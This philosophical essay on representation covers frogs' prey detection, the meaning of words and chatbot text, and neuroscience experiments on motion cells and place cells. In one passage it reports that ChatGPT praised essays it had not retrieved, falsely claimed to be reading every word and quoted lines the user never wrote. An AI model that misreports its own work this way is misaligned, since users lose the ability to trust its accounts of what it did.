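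But real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains why some of their prey is small and nutritious, but it doesn't explain why other prey is a mosquito. Artiga accepts that the content is then something like *a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper*, and says that *bug* would be approximately right. The content again contains an "or", as it did in the causal theory, but a less harmful one. Pellets never fed a dragonfly, so they are not on the list, and a dragonfly that chases one is still mistaken.

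An edible beetle is a harder case for Artiga's account. Suppose a pond has only ever had flies until a small beetle arrives and a frog eats it. On Artiga's account the frog's state was false, although the beetle was in the right place and the frog caught it and was fed. It is hard to see what the frog, or its prey-catching mechanism, got wrong. The mechanism doesn't depend on classifying insects by what explains why some of their properties occur together, even though that is a good way to classify them. The case makes Artiga's extra step look more like a way of choosing a word for frogs' prey than a discovery about frogs. It doesn't refute him, because he mainly wants contents that fit what scientists and ordinary people say, and people do say that frogs catch flies.

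### How much a consumer can settle

Appealing to the consumer works fairly well for explaining why a state is about something in the world and not about light on the retina, and for selecting one reading rule from the many that the vehicle's structure allows. It also gives a reason to count the frog's response to a pellet as a mistake, since pellets contributed nothing to the success that keeps frogs snapping. Neander would disagree about the pellet. But her account mainly explains what the frog can discriminate, and one can accept all of it and still deny that a state is always about what it responds to.

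A consumer's past success can't determine which of two properties a vehicle represents if the difference between them never affected that success. The frog's beetle is one case, and Cummins mentions another. On a view that goes back to Kant, human vision represents space as having Euclidean geometry, the kind taught at school. Physicists now say that space isn't exactly Euclidean. *More about Error* objects that a use theory can't call this an error, because people have only ever used their vision on space as it actually is. But at the scale of rooms and trees, the two geometries differ too little to have affected how well people get around. Past success therefore gives no reason to say that vision represents space as anything more precise than roughly Euclidean.

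How bad this is depends on what is left open. If nothing settled how to read the tank's gauge, the same pointer position could mean *full* or *empty*, and it would make no sense to ask whether it was right. The frog's state is open in a milder way. Whether it means *fly* or *frog food* makes no difference to whether it is right about flies, pellets and hands, and matters only for things like the beetle. Karl Bergman compares this with ordinary vagueness. Nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but plenty of people are clearly bald or clearly not. He adds that this kind of openness would explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog.

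This indeterminacy probably shrinks as an animal finds more uses for the same state. The frog uses its state to feed itself, but a child who sees a fly can swat it, count it, draw it or catch it for a pet frog. Whether the fly is nutritious matters only for the last of these uses, and the child's count of flies would be wrong if it included a beetle. All the uses go well when a fly is there, which is a reason to prefer *fly* as the content of the child's state. Papineau once held that only creatures with beliefs and desires have representations with definite contents, though he has since given this up. That view may have been too strict, but if an animal has only one use for its state, there may be no further fact that makes *fly* a better answer than *food*.

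## Words: vehicles used by speakers and hearers

Unlike a frog's visual state, which has one user and very few uses, the word "fly" passes from one mind to another, and millions of people use it to warn, order, joke and teach.

Suppose the hiker has put her map away and asks a man outside the church for directions. He says, "The station is behind the bakery." The vehicle is the sequence of sounds he makes. He is the producer, and the hiker is the consumer because where she walks depends on which sounds she hears. The target, which is what he is talking about, is the location of this town's station. The content is that the station is behind the bakery.

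A hearer can also make mistakes. Millikan discusses Cummins's example of a mechanism in people whose function is to represent what the current sentence means. If the man says "bakery" and the hiker hears "brewery", her mechanism has missed its target, even if the station is also behind the brewery.

### One word or two

The man's sounds are tokens of English words, but a shared shape can't be what makes two tokens the same word. Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that English has two words "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. Conversely, a printed "station" and a mumbled one are the same word, though they have no physical resemblance.

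The philosopher David Kaplan proposed in 1990 that a speaker's intention determines which word he utters. If he has picked up a word from others and sincerely intends to repeat it, he does repeat it, however badly he pronounces it. On this view, tokens of a word are related by descent, like members of a family, and need not look alike.

Stojnić objects that people make slips of the tongue. A player who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" instead, and the word he has said is "bat". In the usual psychological models of speech, the thought of a racket activates the entry for "racket" in the speaker's mental store of words and, less strongly, the entries for related words. Occasionally one of the related entries is selected instead. Stojnić holds that the selected entry determines which word the player said. Two people have said the same word if their selected entries trace back,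 through a chain of people learning from each other, to the same coining.

Stojnić seems right about slips. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the role of intention with a different case in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say that Sita's statement was false, so she must have used the word for the animal. But this doesn't favour intention over Stojnić's account, because Sita's speech mechanisms also selected the animal word.

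Both accounts sort words by their history, which fits the requirement that we can identify a vehicle without mentioning its content. The Italian "burro" and the Spanish "burro" are different words with the same spelling. In principle, a historian could tell them apart by tracing who learned each word from whom, without knowing what either means.

### The man with the martini

In 1966 the philosopher Keith Donnellan described someone at a party who sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains water, but the question is still about the man holding it, and a friend who knows him can answer it. This is true even if the only person drinking a martini, and so the only one the words fit, is in the kitchen.

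The target here is the man the speaker is looking at, and he doesn't meet the condition her words specify. Saul Kripke later distinguished *speaker's reference*, which is what a speaker is talking about, from *semantic reference*, which is what the words themselves pick out.

Speakers and hearers can also have different targets. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means that Mary should receive hers at six o'clock. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the doctor's watch stopped an hour ago at four o'clock. A nurse who gives Jane the drug at seven can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

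The doctor's sentence may have had more than one target. Cummins assigns targets to uses, and a spoken sentence has at least two uses, one by the speaker and one by the hearer. They have the same target when the hearer understands the speaker correctly. We have to know whom the doctor had in mind to explain why he said "she", but whether the nurse was at fault depends on whom his words and gesture picked out for anyone standing there.

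### Three accounts of how words get their content

Paul Grice hoped to explain what words mean in a language by what speakers mean when they use them. Roughly, the man outside the church means that the station is behind the bakery because he intends the hiker to believe it, and to believe it partly because she recognises that intention. On this account, words have only derived aboutness, which they get from speakers' intentions.

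Intentions don't always match the public meaning of a sentence. Suppose the doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to the nurse. The nurse is wrong about what the doctor meant but has not misread the sentence. A follower of Grice can reply that people generally use this sentence to remind each other of tests. That may be so, but then much of the explanation depends on what people generally do.

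David Lewis made convention the centre of his account in *Convention* (1969). He defined a convention as a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to, although a different one would have served as well. For example, nothing about the sound of "station" makes it especially suited to stations. Lewis held that a population uses a particular language when its members have a convention of being truthful in that language. A stray text message does not disturb this convention. The aboutness of words is still derived, but it comes from the expectations and preferences of a whole population, so no single speaker has to supply it.

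Hattiangadi and Schoubye think individual intentions are still necessary, because something has to determine which convention applies. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English.

On Millikan's account, speakers keep copying a form such as "station" because hearers' responses to it have often enough served both speakers and hearers. A new use of the word gets its content from that history, just as a bee's dance gets its content from the history of such dances, and neither speaker nor hearer has to think about the other's mind. Millikan compares understanding speech to perception. Rain sounds one way on a roof and another on snow, and she treats the sentence "It's raining" as the way it sounds when it reaches us through English.

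Critics reply that hearers often have to think about the speaker's mind. Someone in Paris may say "It's raining" on the telephone and be talking about Chicago. This is a real difficulty for the comparison with perception, but it concerns the target. The history of the phrase can determine what sort of weather it specifies even if the hearer has to work out which city the speaker means.

It is less obvious whether words have derived aboutness on Millikan's account. On her theory, a bee's dance does not derive its content from the follower's mental map, because past flights to nectar explain the content of both. Similarly, a sentence about rain could get its content directly from past occasions when it was raining and saying so benefited people, even though the sentence usually helps a hearer by giving her a belief about rain. On this reading, the aboutness of words is not derived, although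 words would not exist without thinkers. This is easier to accept for "rain" than for "unicorn", because there have been no unicorns for anyone to benefit from.

### Clay, sand and a borrowed name

Until 1952 nobody alive could read Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and Greece. Scholars had sorted its signs and noticed groups of words that began alike and ended differently, so they had identified vehicles without knowing their content. Michael Ventris then worked out that the language was an early form of Greek. Many of the tablets turned out to be palace records of things like sheep, wool and oil.

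Ventris discovered, rather than decided, what the tablets were about. This is true on all three accounts, because the scribes' intentions, the conventions of their language and the history of its words were all in place more than three thousand years earlier. The tablets' consumers were palace clerks.

The short rows of signs on seals from the ancient Indus valley are a harder case, because scholars dispute whether they record a language. If they don't, any reading of them as sentences is wrong, however neat. Neat readings are too easy to find, because any set of marks can be interpreted in infinitely many possible languages, a point Hattiangadi and Schoubye take from Lewis.

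*What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, by Steffen Koch, quotes the philosopher Mitchell Green on dust that settles into the shape of a Swahili sentence. Green says that there are no words there, because the grammar of the sentence did not affect how the dust fell.

The hiker could still follow the arrow and catch her train, just as she could use a damp stain as a map if it happened to match the streets. The marks would then be about the station for her, because she would be reading them by a rule she learned from real signs. But she could not misread the marks, because they have no meaning of their own, whereas the first person to read a clay tablet can easily misread it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term *ersatz meaning* for the meaning that readers supply when they treat marks as if a competent speaker had produced them.

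The third test is a name used by someone who knows almost nothing about its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Kripke's explanation is that the name reached Luke through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Kripke added that a learner must intend to use the name as his source did. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new use.

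The analysis still applies to Luke, though he can do little with respect to Peano, because he can look Peano up or ask a teacher, and people who know more can use the name to identify the right man. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about trees. A person who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if he points at an elm and calls it a beech, because he uses the word for whatever the experts use it for. So, as with a map, the consumers who matter include everyone equipped to use the word, not just the current speaker or listener.

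### Cummins and Millikan on "John loves Jane"

Cummins doesn't think sentences are representations. For him, a representation shares a structure with what it represents, whereas the words of a natural language mean what they do by convention. He says sentences "convey messages" without having the structure of what they convey.

Millikan replies that the structure lies in the relations between possible sentences, as it does with bee dances. "John loves Jane" differs from "Jane loves John" in which name comes first, and the situations differ in who loves whom. Changing "John" to "June" changes only the lover. It is arbitrary that English puts the lover first, but not that some systematic rule connects the sentences with the situations.

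Her reply shows that sentences share a structure with the world in this sense, though a thinner one than a map's. Differences between sentences correspond to differences between situations, but the shape of the word "loves" doesn't resemble loving. Cummins could accept this and keep the word "representation" for things like maps. On the three-part analysis, a sentence can be a vehicle whether or not we call it a representation, because a vehicle only has to affect what its consumer does about a target.

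### Text that nobody wrote

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots use such models to answer questions. Suppose the hiker asks a chatbot for directions and it prints, "The station is behind the bakery." In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text alone gives a system only the form of words. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people ashore. They argued that it might learn to use "coconut" exactly as those people do but could not connect the word with coconuts.

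Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in the training text already have a history that connects them to things. They imagine Luke, who learned the name "Peano" from one line of text and has no other contact with Peano. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to converse. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano.

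They think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. They leave it open, because belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. The example of Izzy doesn't settle this, since we naturally assume that a person in a chamber has intentions.

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that a model needs no such intention. In his reply to Green, he explains that Kripke required one only because people are free to start a new use of a name, as the aardvark's owner did. Engineers design a model to keep using names as its training texts do, so its design provides the continuity that would otherwise come from a speaker's intention. This seems broadly right, though a user can tell a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark, and its next "Napoleon" is then presumably about the aardvark. There is still a chain in that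 case, because the chatbot takes the name from her instead of from its training texts.

Green suggested that sensitivity to grammar is enough to make a machine's words real words with their usual meanings. Koch objects that he could make up the name "Buguhajorishka" and use it in a grammatical sentence without referring to anyone who happened to have that name.

### Libraries and photocopiers

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the view that language models are like the photocopier in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no ideas of their own. The obvious objection is that models produce sentences that nobody has written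 before.

Lederman and Mahowald answer it by asking what different processes preserve:

| How the marks came about | Do the single words have meaning? | Does the whole sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Wind in sand | No | No |
| A photocopier | Yes | Yes |
| A program that copies single words at random from human texts | Yes | No, even if the result looks like a sentence |
| A program that chooses each word by the word before it | Yes | Probably not, though it is a borderline case |
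| A program that replaces a name in a human sentence with another name | Yes | Yes |
| A large language model | Yes | Yes |

The random program might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by chance, because nothing in the process relates the words to each other. The program that replaces names might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but meaningful because the program preserved the structure of the original.

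Language models preserve what Lederman and Mahowald call *intelligibility*, which is less strict than structure. Being grammatical is not enough to make a string intelligible, since a grammatical string can be nonsense. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and they would presumably produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish instead.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that correlate with intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same statistical patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would be identical to one trained on English texts, so it would print the same strings.

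But the same is true of a photocopier. It would copy that community's books exactly as it copies ours, and the copies would mean what the books meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, so a process can evidently pass on meaning without being sensitive to what that meaning is. They can still say that a model, unlike a photocopier, does not reproduce whole texts. The dispute is then about whether intelligibility is enough to make a new sentence meaningful.

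Their second objection concerns words. A model first converts text into numbered fragments, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. So when a model prints "bat", they argue, there is no fact about which word it is. Stone and Stojnić describe how models then compute a different list of numbers for each occurrence, depending on the words around it, and how training separates the occurrences of "racket" that appear near "tennis" and "serve" from the others. This looks quite like selecting one of two entries in a store of words, and Stojnić thinks such a selection determines which word is used in human speech.

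### Meaning without a speaker

Stone and Stojnić set out the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third, and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, because slips of the tongue and misdirected messages show that human words can mean something their speaker didn't intend.

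They also argue that critics of chatbots need the text to be meaningful. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not retrieved, and when she asked whether it was really reading them, it printed, "I am actually reading them—every word." It also quoted lines she had never written. Critics can call these statements false only if the statements have meaning.

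Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the statements are false on their most natural interpretation, which readers supply. That is enough to support Guinzburg's complaint. But this reply treats the chatbot's text like the writing in the sand, even though people have used the words on her screen for centuries and the chatbot printed them because of how people had used them.

Millikan's account gives good reason to think that the words keep their content, because the model reproduces forms that exist because they have served speakers and hearers. Lewis's account also supports this conclusion, but less clearly, because it is doubtful that a model can take part in a convention of truthfulness. The text is meaningless only on an account that requires an intention behind each token, and such an account already has trouble with the doctor's misdirected message.

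### What readers use the text for, and what the model means

None of this shows that a chatbot means anything by its words. Koch, Mandelkern and Linzen, and Stone and Stojnić all set that question aside, and the three-part analysis explains why they can. When the hiker reads "The station is behind the bakery", she is the consumer, and her question made the town's station the target. If the station is somewhere else, the sentence misrepresents it, even if the chatbot had no target of its own.

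The reader's use also helps settle whom a name refers to when many people share it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a system that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score. If the name referred to whoever was the main source of its uses in the training text, the system might be talking about a famous boxer. But the customer takes the message to be about himself, and surely applies it to the right target, because the exchange is about his account.

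Lederman and Mahowald describe a case in which one might attribute a target to the model too. They asked the chatbot version of GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a new name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably no human text had used it for him, so the name can't have inherited that reference from human text.

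They consider whether the reference could come from people elsewhere in the process: those who rated the model's answers in training, its creators, the user who wrote the prompt, or the reader. The creators' intentions seem a poor source. If two teams had built the same model, one only to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful text. This is also a problem for attempts to ground meaning in design. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, and appeals to design intentions and derivative reference instead.

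Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising source of the meaning of "Marion Starlight", but a reader could understand the story equally well if the wind had formed the words by chance. They suggest that the simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. For an interpretationist such as Dennett, who attributes intentions on the basis of behaviour, this would be evidence that the model really has intentions.

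A simpler explanation of how readers manage is that the facts about Marion Starlight consist of ordinary words with ordinary histories, and they fit Robespierre, so a reader can take the name to stand for whoever fits them. That explains what the text can be about for the reader, but not what we should say if one of the facts were wrong. With a human author, we would say that she had made a mistake about Robespierre, because she had him in mind. To say the same of the model, we would need evidence that it had settled on him before anyone guessed. We could ask it further questions many times, starting from the same point in the conversation, and see whether the answers kept fitting the same man. If they fitted Robespierre on one run and Danton on another, the reader would still have a target, but we would have little reason to think that the model did.

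## Brain states: from recorded activity to use by the animal

Anyone can hear a spoken sentence, and we can ask listeners what they took it to mean. But a neuroscientist who wants to know what a monkey's brain represents has to find both the vehicle and its consumer among billions of cells. She usually begins by showing the monkey something and recording what some of the cells do.

### What a decoder finds

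In the simplest studies, researchers vary a stimulus and look for brain activity that varies with it. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, responds more strongly to faces than to houses, so researchers commonly say that it represents faces. They can also train a *decoder*, a program that predicts the stimulus from recorded activity. According to *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (2017), statistical correlation underlies nearly all uses of "representation" in neuroscience, and researchers are not strict about which statistic they use.

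Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2026, try to set out what different kinds of evidence establish. They imagine someone who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record a response in her brain. The response is *sensitive* to ripeness to the extent that one could infer ripeness from it:

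Sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

Here *s* is ripeness and *r* is the response. *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about ripeness before observing the response, and *I*(*s*; *r*) is how much of that uncertainty the response removes. A decoder's performance usually gives a low estimate of sensitivity, since a better decoder might extract more information.

Suppose there are 100 apples, of which 45 are red and ripe, 5 red and unripe, 5 green and ripe, and 45 green and unripe. Some cells in her brain fire whenever an apple is red. A decoder that outputs "ripe" when they fire and "unripe" when they don't will be right for 90 of the 100 apples. The cells' response removes about 0.53 of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness, so their sensitivity is 0.53, the same as for the signal that was right 90% of the time. But these cells respond only to colour. They fire for all 50 red apples, ripe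 or unripe, so their sensitivity to ripeness is zero if we hold colour fixed.

A careful experimenter can avoid this mistake by varying colour and ripeness separately. But even if she finds activity that depends on ripeness, another problem remains. According to the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, information about a source can't increase along a causal chain. So if the fusiform face area gets all its information about a face through the eyes, the cells of the eyes carry at least as much. Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated decoders can already recover an object's category from early visual areas. If being decodable were enough for representation, the cells of the eyes would represent faces too.

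In 2019 the philosophers Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein attacked what they called the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. A decoder may exploit differences that nothing in the brain responds to. It is then an outside consumer of the activity, as the forester is of tree rings. The neuroscientist Romain Brette has a related objection to talk of a neural "code". An experimenter can match firing to stimuli because she knows independently what the stimuli were, but the rest of the brain receives only the firing.

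Some researchers deliberately use simple decoders that just compute a weighted sum, because a single cell further along could perhaps do the same. Such a decoder is a hypothesis about a consumer in the brain, but its success shows only that the activity is usable, not that the brain uses it. In *Use and usability* (2026), which deals with concepts of representation in four fields, Pohl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a brain area into which activity merely spills over from its neighbour. The area's activity could carry information about an apple's ripeness, and even predict whether a person will eat it, although it contributes nothing to her decision.

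Recording and decoding supply a candidate vehicle and a condition it correlates with. To find out whether the animal uses the vehicle, an experimenter has to apply the first test for a consumer, which is to change the vehicle while leaving everything else alone.

### An electrode among the motion cells

Cells in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex each respond best to motion in one direction. Neighbouring cells mostly respond best to similar directions, so a small electric current can excite a cluster of cells tuned to roughly the same direction. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, used such currents to test whether monkeys rely on these cells to judge the direction of motion.

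In *Microstimulation in visual area MT*, Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues (1992) trained rhesus monkeys to watch a display in which some dots moved together and the rest moved at random. The monkeys then reported one of two opposite directions by looking at one of two lights. On half the trials, in random order, a current excited cells that preferred one of those directions. The current had a significant effect in 89 of 139 experiments, and in 86 of those 89 it made the monkeys choose the cells' preferred direction more often.

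Suppose the cells respond most strongly to upward motion. The vehicle is their firing, and the target is the motion of the dots in the part of the display the cells respond to. The content is roughly *upward motion there*. The consumer is whatever combines activity from MT into a choice. If the dots drift down and the current makes the monkey report that they went up, the experimenter has produced a misrepresentation, as someone does by holding a lit match under a thermostat in a freezing room.

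Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. The current made choices of the preferred direction faster and choices of the opposite direction slower. They concluded that the brain compares the evidence for the two directions and adds it up until the total reaches a threshold. This is evidence against the idea that the current simply pushes the eyes towards one of the lights, in which case the cells would be a relay.

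To take invented numbers, suppose the "up" cells fire 60 times a second and the "down" cells 40 times when the dots drift up, and the other way round when they drift down. The consumer accumulates the difference and chooses when it reaches 10 in either direction. Without current, either choice takes half a second. If the current adds 10 firings a second to the "up" cells, the difference when the dots drift up rises from 20 to 30 a second, and the monkey chooses after a third of a second. When they drift down, the difference shrinks from 20 to 10 a second, and the choice takes a full second. A mechanism like this weighs the current against other signals, as we would expect a consumer to do.

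Damaging the vehicle also impairs performance. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that chemical lesions of MT made monkeys worse at the task, and that single cells in MT are sensitive enough to account for how well the monkeys perform.

The exact identity of the consumer is still unclear. One candidate is LIP, an area of the parietal cortex where stimulation changes how quickly monkeys report a direction. The monkeys also did not report what they saw. They may have seemed to see upward motion, or they may only have felt inclined to answer "up". The analysis does not depend on which is true, because the monkey uses the activity either way.

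It matters more that the stimulation is unnatural. A current makes many neighbouring cells fire together at a rhythm the experimenter sets. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, point out that such interventions are usually too crude to separate the effects of a representation's components from the effects of the whole. The MT experiments show that something in the monkey responds to the cluster in a way that suits the cluster's preferred direction. They don't show whether it responds to the rate of firing, the timing, or the activity of a few particular cells, so we still don't know which differences in firing are differences between vehicles.

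### A mouse that licks too soon

A *place cell* in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Different cells fire in different places, so a decoder can estimate a mouse's location from which cells are firing. Researchers found it harder to establish whether the mouse itself relies on these cells.

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) trained mice to run along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To get sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times there. If it licked more than ten times elsewhere, it failed the trial and had to wait at least ten seconds for the next one. The mice succeeded on about 61% of trials.

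The cells contained two added proteins, one that glows when a cell is active and one that makes the cell fire when light hits it. In each session the team could therefore record about 600 cells, identify the roughly 140 that were place cells, and use a laser to make selected ones fire. They stimulated these cells for one second as the mouse passed a point in the middle of the track.

When the experimenters stimulated cells that preferred the reward zone, the mice licked more at the point of stimulation, although the zone was still ahead of them. This was the average result over 12 sessions with 8 mice, and only about 15 of the targeted cells responded in a typical session. Stimulating cells that preferred the start of the track produced no extra licking. Neither did stimulating cells that were not place cells, although more of these responded. The effect was therefore not due to the light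 or to general excitement in the hippocampus.

The vehicle here is the joint activity of the reward-zone cells, and the target is the mouse's current position on the track. The content seems to be *in the reward zone*, which was false when the laser came on. The consumers are the mechanisms that control licking and running, but the experiment did not locate them.

The extra licking alone would fit other contents equally well, such as *sugar water is coming* or an instruction to lick. But when the team fired start-zone cells in the middle of the track, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than in the sessions with reward-zone cells. A mouse might well do this if it took itself to be back near the start. The behavior would be harder to explain if place cells only carried instructions about licking. The evidence is modest, since it comes from seven mice, and on some trials they stopped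 in the right zone but failed to lick in time.

Robinson and colleagues tried to keep the stimulation realistic, and the activity it produced was weaker than the cells' natural activity, but its pattern was still artificial. The laser activated the cells in five groups based on their location in the brain, whereas in a running mouse they fire according to its position on the track. The laser probably also stimulated some unintended cells. Activating place cells suppressed others that would normally have been active at that point. This suggests that the artificial signal took part in the circuit's normal competition between cells for different places, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the mouse was responding to the activated cells or to the suppression of the usual ones.

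The stimulation also changed the system under study. Over successive trials with stimulation of reward-zone cells, the mice slowed down earlier and earlier, eventually before the laser came on. Afterwards, the cells' preferred places had shifted towards the middle of the track, both in the cells that the laser had activated and in others. *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* provides independent evidence that light can have this kind of effect: 300 milliseconds of stimulation at a fixed point on a virtual track engaged the process by which a single cell acquires a preferred place. The content of the same firing may therefore have been changing by the later trials, so the earlier trials are a better guide to what it meant to the mouse.

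### Correlation, cause and purpose

Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish three claims neuroscientists may be making when they call activity a representation: that it correlates with what it represents, that it has a characteristic effect on behaviour, and that the behaviour, and so the representation, serves a goal or purpose. They call the third aspect *teleology*. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, gives the example of a mouse whose cells fire when it sees a predator. The firing makes the mouse run away, and its purpose is to help the mouse survive.

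The three aspects do not match vehicle, target and consumer one for one:

| Aspect | What it contributes to the analysis | In area MT | In the hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A candidate vehicle, and a condition that goes with it | Cells fire most for one direction of motion | Cells fire most on one stretch of track |
| Causal role | Evidence of a consumer | A current changes the monkey's choice | Light makes the mouse lick early |
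| Teleology | A reason to assign one target and content, and so to call some uses mistakes | Animals benefit from telling which way things are moving | Licking in the right place earned sugar water |

The target has no row of its own because it belongs to a single use, while a correlation holds over many occasions. Without the third row, an experimenter could describe the early licking as an effect of the laser but would have no grounds for calling it a mistake about where the mouse was.

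On Millikan's account, a mechanism's purpose depends on the past effects that explain why it is there. On a forward-looking account, a system has a goal if it would adjust its behaviour to reach the same outcome from many starting points and around many obstacles, and a part's function is what it contributes to reaching that outcome. Swampman would then have functions, and perhaps representations, on his first walk. However, it is hard to say how much flexibility a system needs before it has a goal. The two accounts agree about the mice, because the sugar water explains why they learned to lick in the zone and is also what their behaviour is organised to obtain.

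It may be harder to agree about more complicated systems, whose purpose is often unclear. Baker and colleagues mention three proposals about what early visual cortex is for: encoding scenes economically, helping the animal recognise objects, and helping establish how certain things are.

Their 2021 version also required a representation to play its causal role *exclusively*. If either of two parallel groups of cells were enough to produce the behaviour, neither could be *the* representation. The requirement had a sensible aim, which was to exclude mere relays by making researchers specify a mechanism. But a hiker who carries a map and also remembers the way has two representations of the town, and she could lose either one and still get there. A vehicle can represent something even when another vehicle could replace it, so the three-part version seems better.

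### What researchers mean by the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, examined whether neuroscientists expect a representation to have a consumer. They surveyed 736 people, and their analysis covers 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read short descriptions of brain studies and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the brain activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it.

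Nearly everyone surveyed agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists read about a particular piece of brain activity, they were on average neutral about whether it represented the stimulus. They were more willing to say that it responded to the stimulus, processed it or carried information about it. Most answers lay near the middle, so the neutral average was not the result of two opposed groups cancelling out.

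In one study, some participants learned only that a brain area responded to faces, while others also learned that it belonged to a wider network for recognising them. The extra information had no detectable effect on whether they said the area represented faces. Another study described an area that normally responded to faces but once responded to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, but philosophers were less reluctant.

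Favela and Machery suspect that the researchers' concept is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs like smoke. That is possible, but a neutral answer is also a reasonable response to a story that reports only a correlation. The story about the network is a better test, but, as *Commentary on Favela and Machery* notes, it used "function" to mean a causal role in a larger system. Participants did not learn what the area was *for*, or what happened when somebody interfered with it. A survey that described the MT experiment, with and without the current, would better show whether evidence of use matters to researchers.

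It is also unclear how much harm it does to use the word "representation" imprecisely. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientists often don't know what they are looking for until they find it, and that a premature definition suggests a precision that isn't there. Favela and Machery have since moved some way towards this view. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, a later piece of theirs suggests that different uses of the word may help researchers from different fields to communicate. Even if they do, an experimenter who has only a decoder still needs to know that she hasn't yet found a consumer.

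### Is the content only the scientist's gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that brains contain vehicles and that computational theories explain what they do, but denies that content is part of those theories. A theory of the monkey's choice would specify a mathematical function that subtracts one firing rate from another, accumulates the difference, and stops at a threshold. "Upward motion" belongs to what she calls a *gloss*, which scientists add to show how computing this function helps the monkey with a task that interests them. The same circuit could compute the same function in an animal's hearing, and the gloss would then mention sounds.

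Her view explains why scientists can disagree about content while agreeing about every detail of a circuit. But Martínez objects that such a theory explains only what brain activity represents for cognitive scientists, when we wanted to know what it represents for the system that contains it. The MT experiment supports him up to a point. If the dots drift down and the monkey reports "up", it loses its reward. The subtraction was correct, so to explain the failure we have to mention how the cells' firing is related to the dots. That relation, and the monkey's dependence on it, would exist even if no scientist had studied them.

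Egan could agree and reply that the firing has many such relations, including one to changing patterns of light in the eye, and that we pick out the dots because of what we want to explain. But the monkey's success depends on the dots in a way that it doesn't depend on any one pattern of light, so the choice isn't only ours. Her position is stronger for finer distinctions. Nothing in the monkey's task seems to settle whether the content is *upward motion* or *more upward than downward motion*, just as nothing in a frog's feeding settles whether its visual state means *fly* or *food*. In these cases, a scientist's choice of words may well go beyond the facts about the animal.

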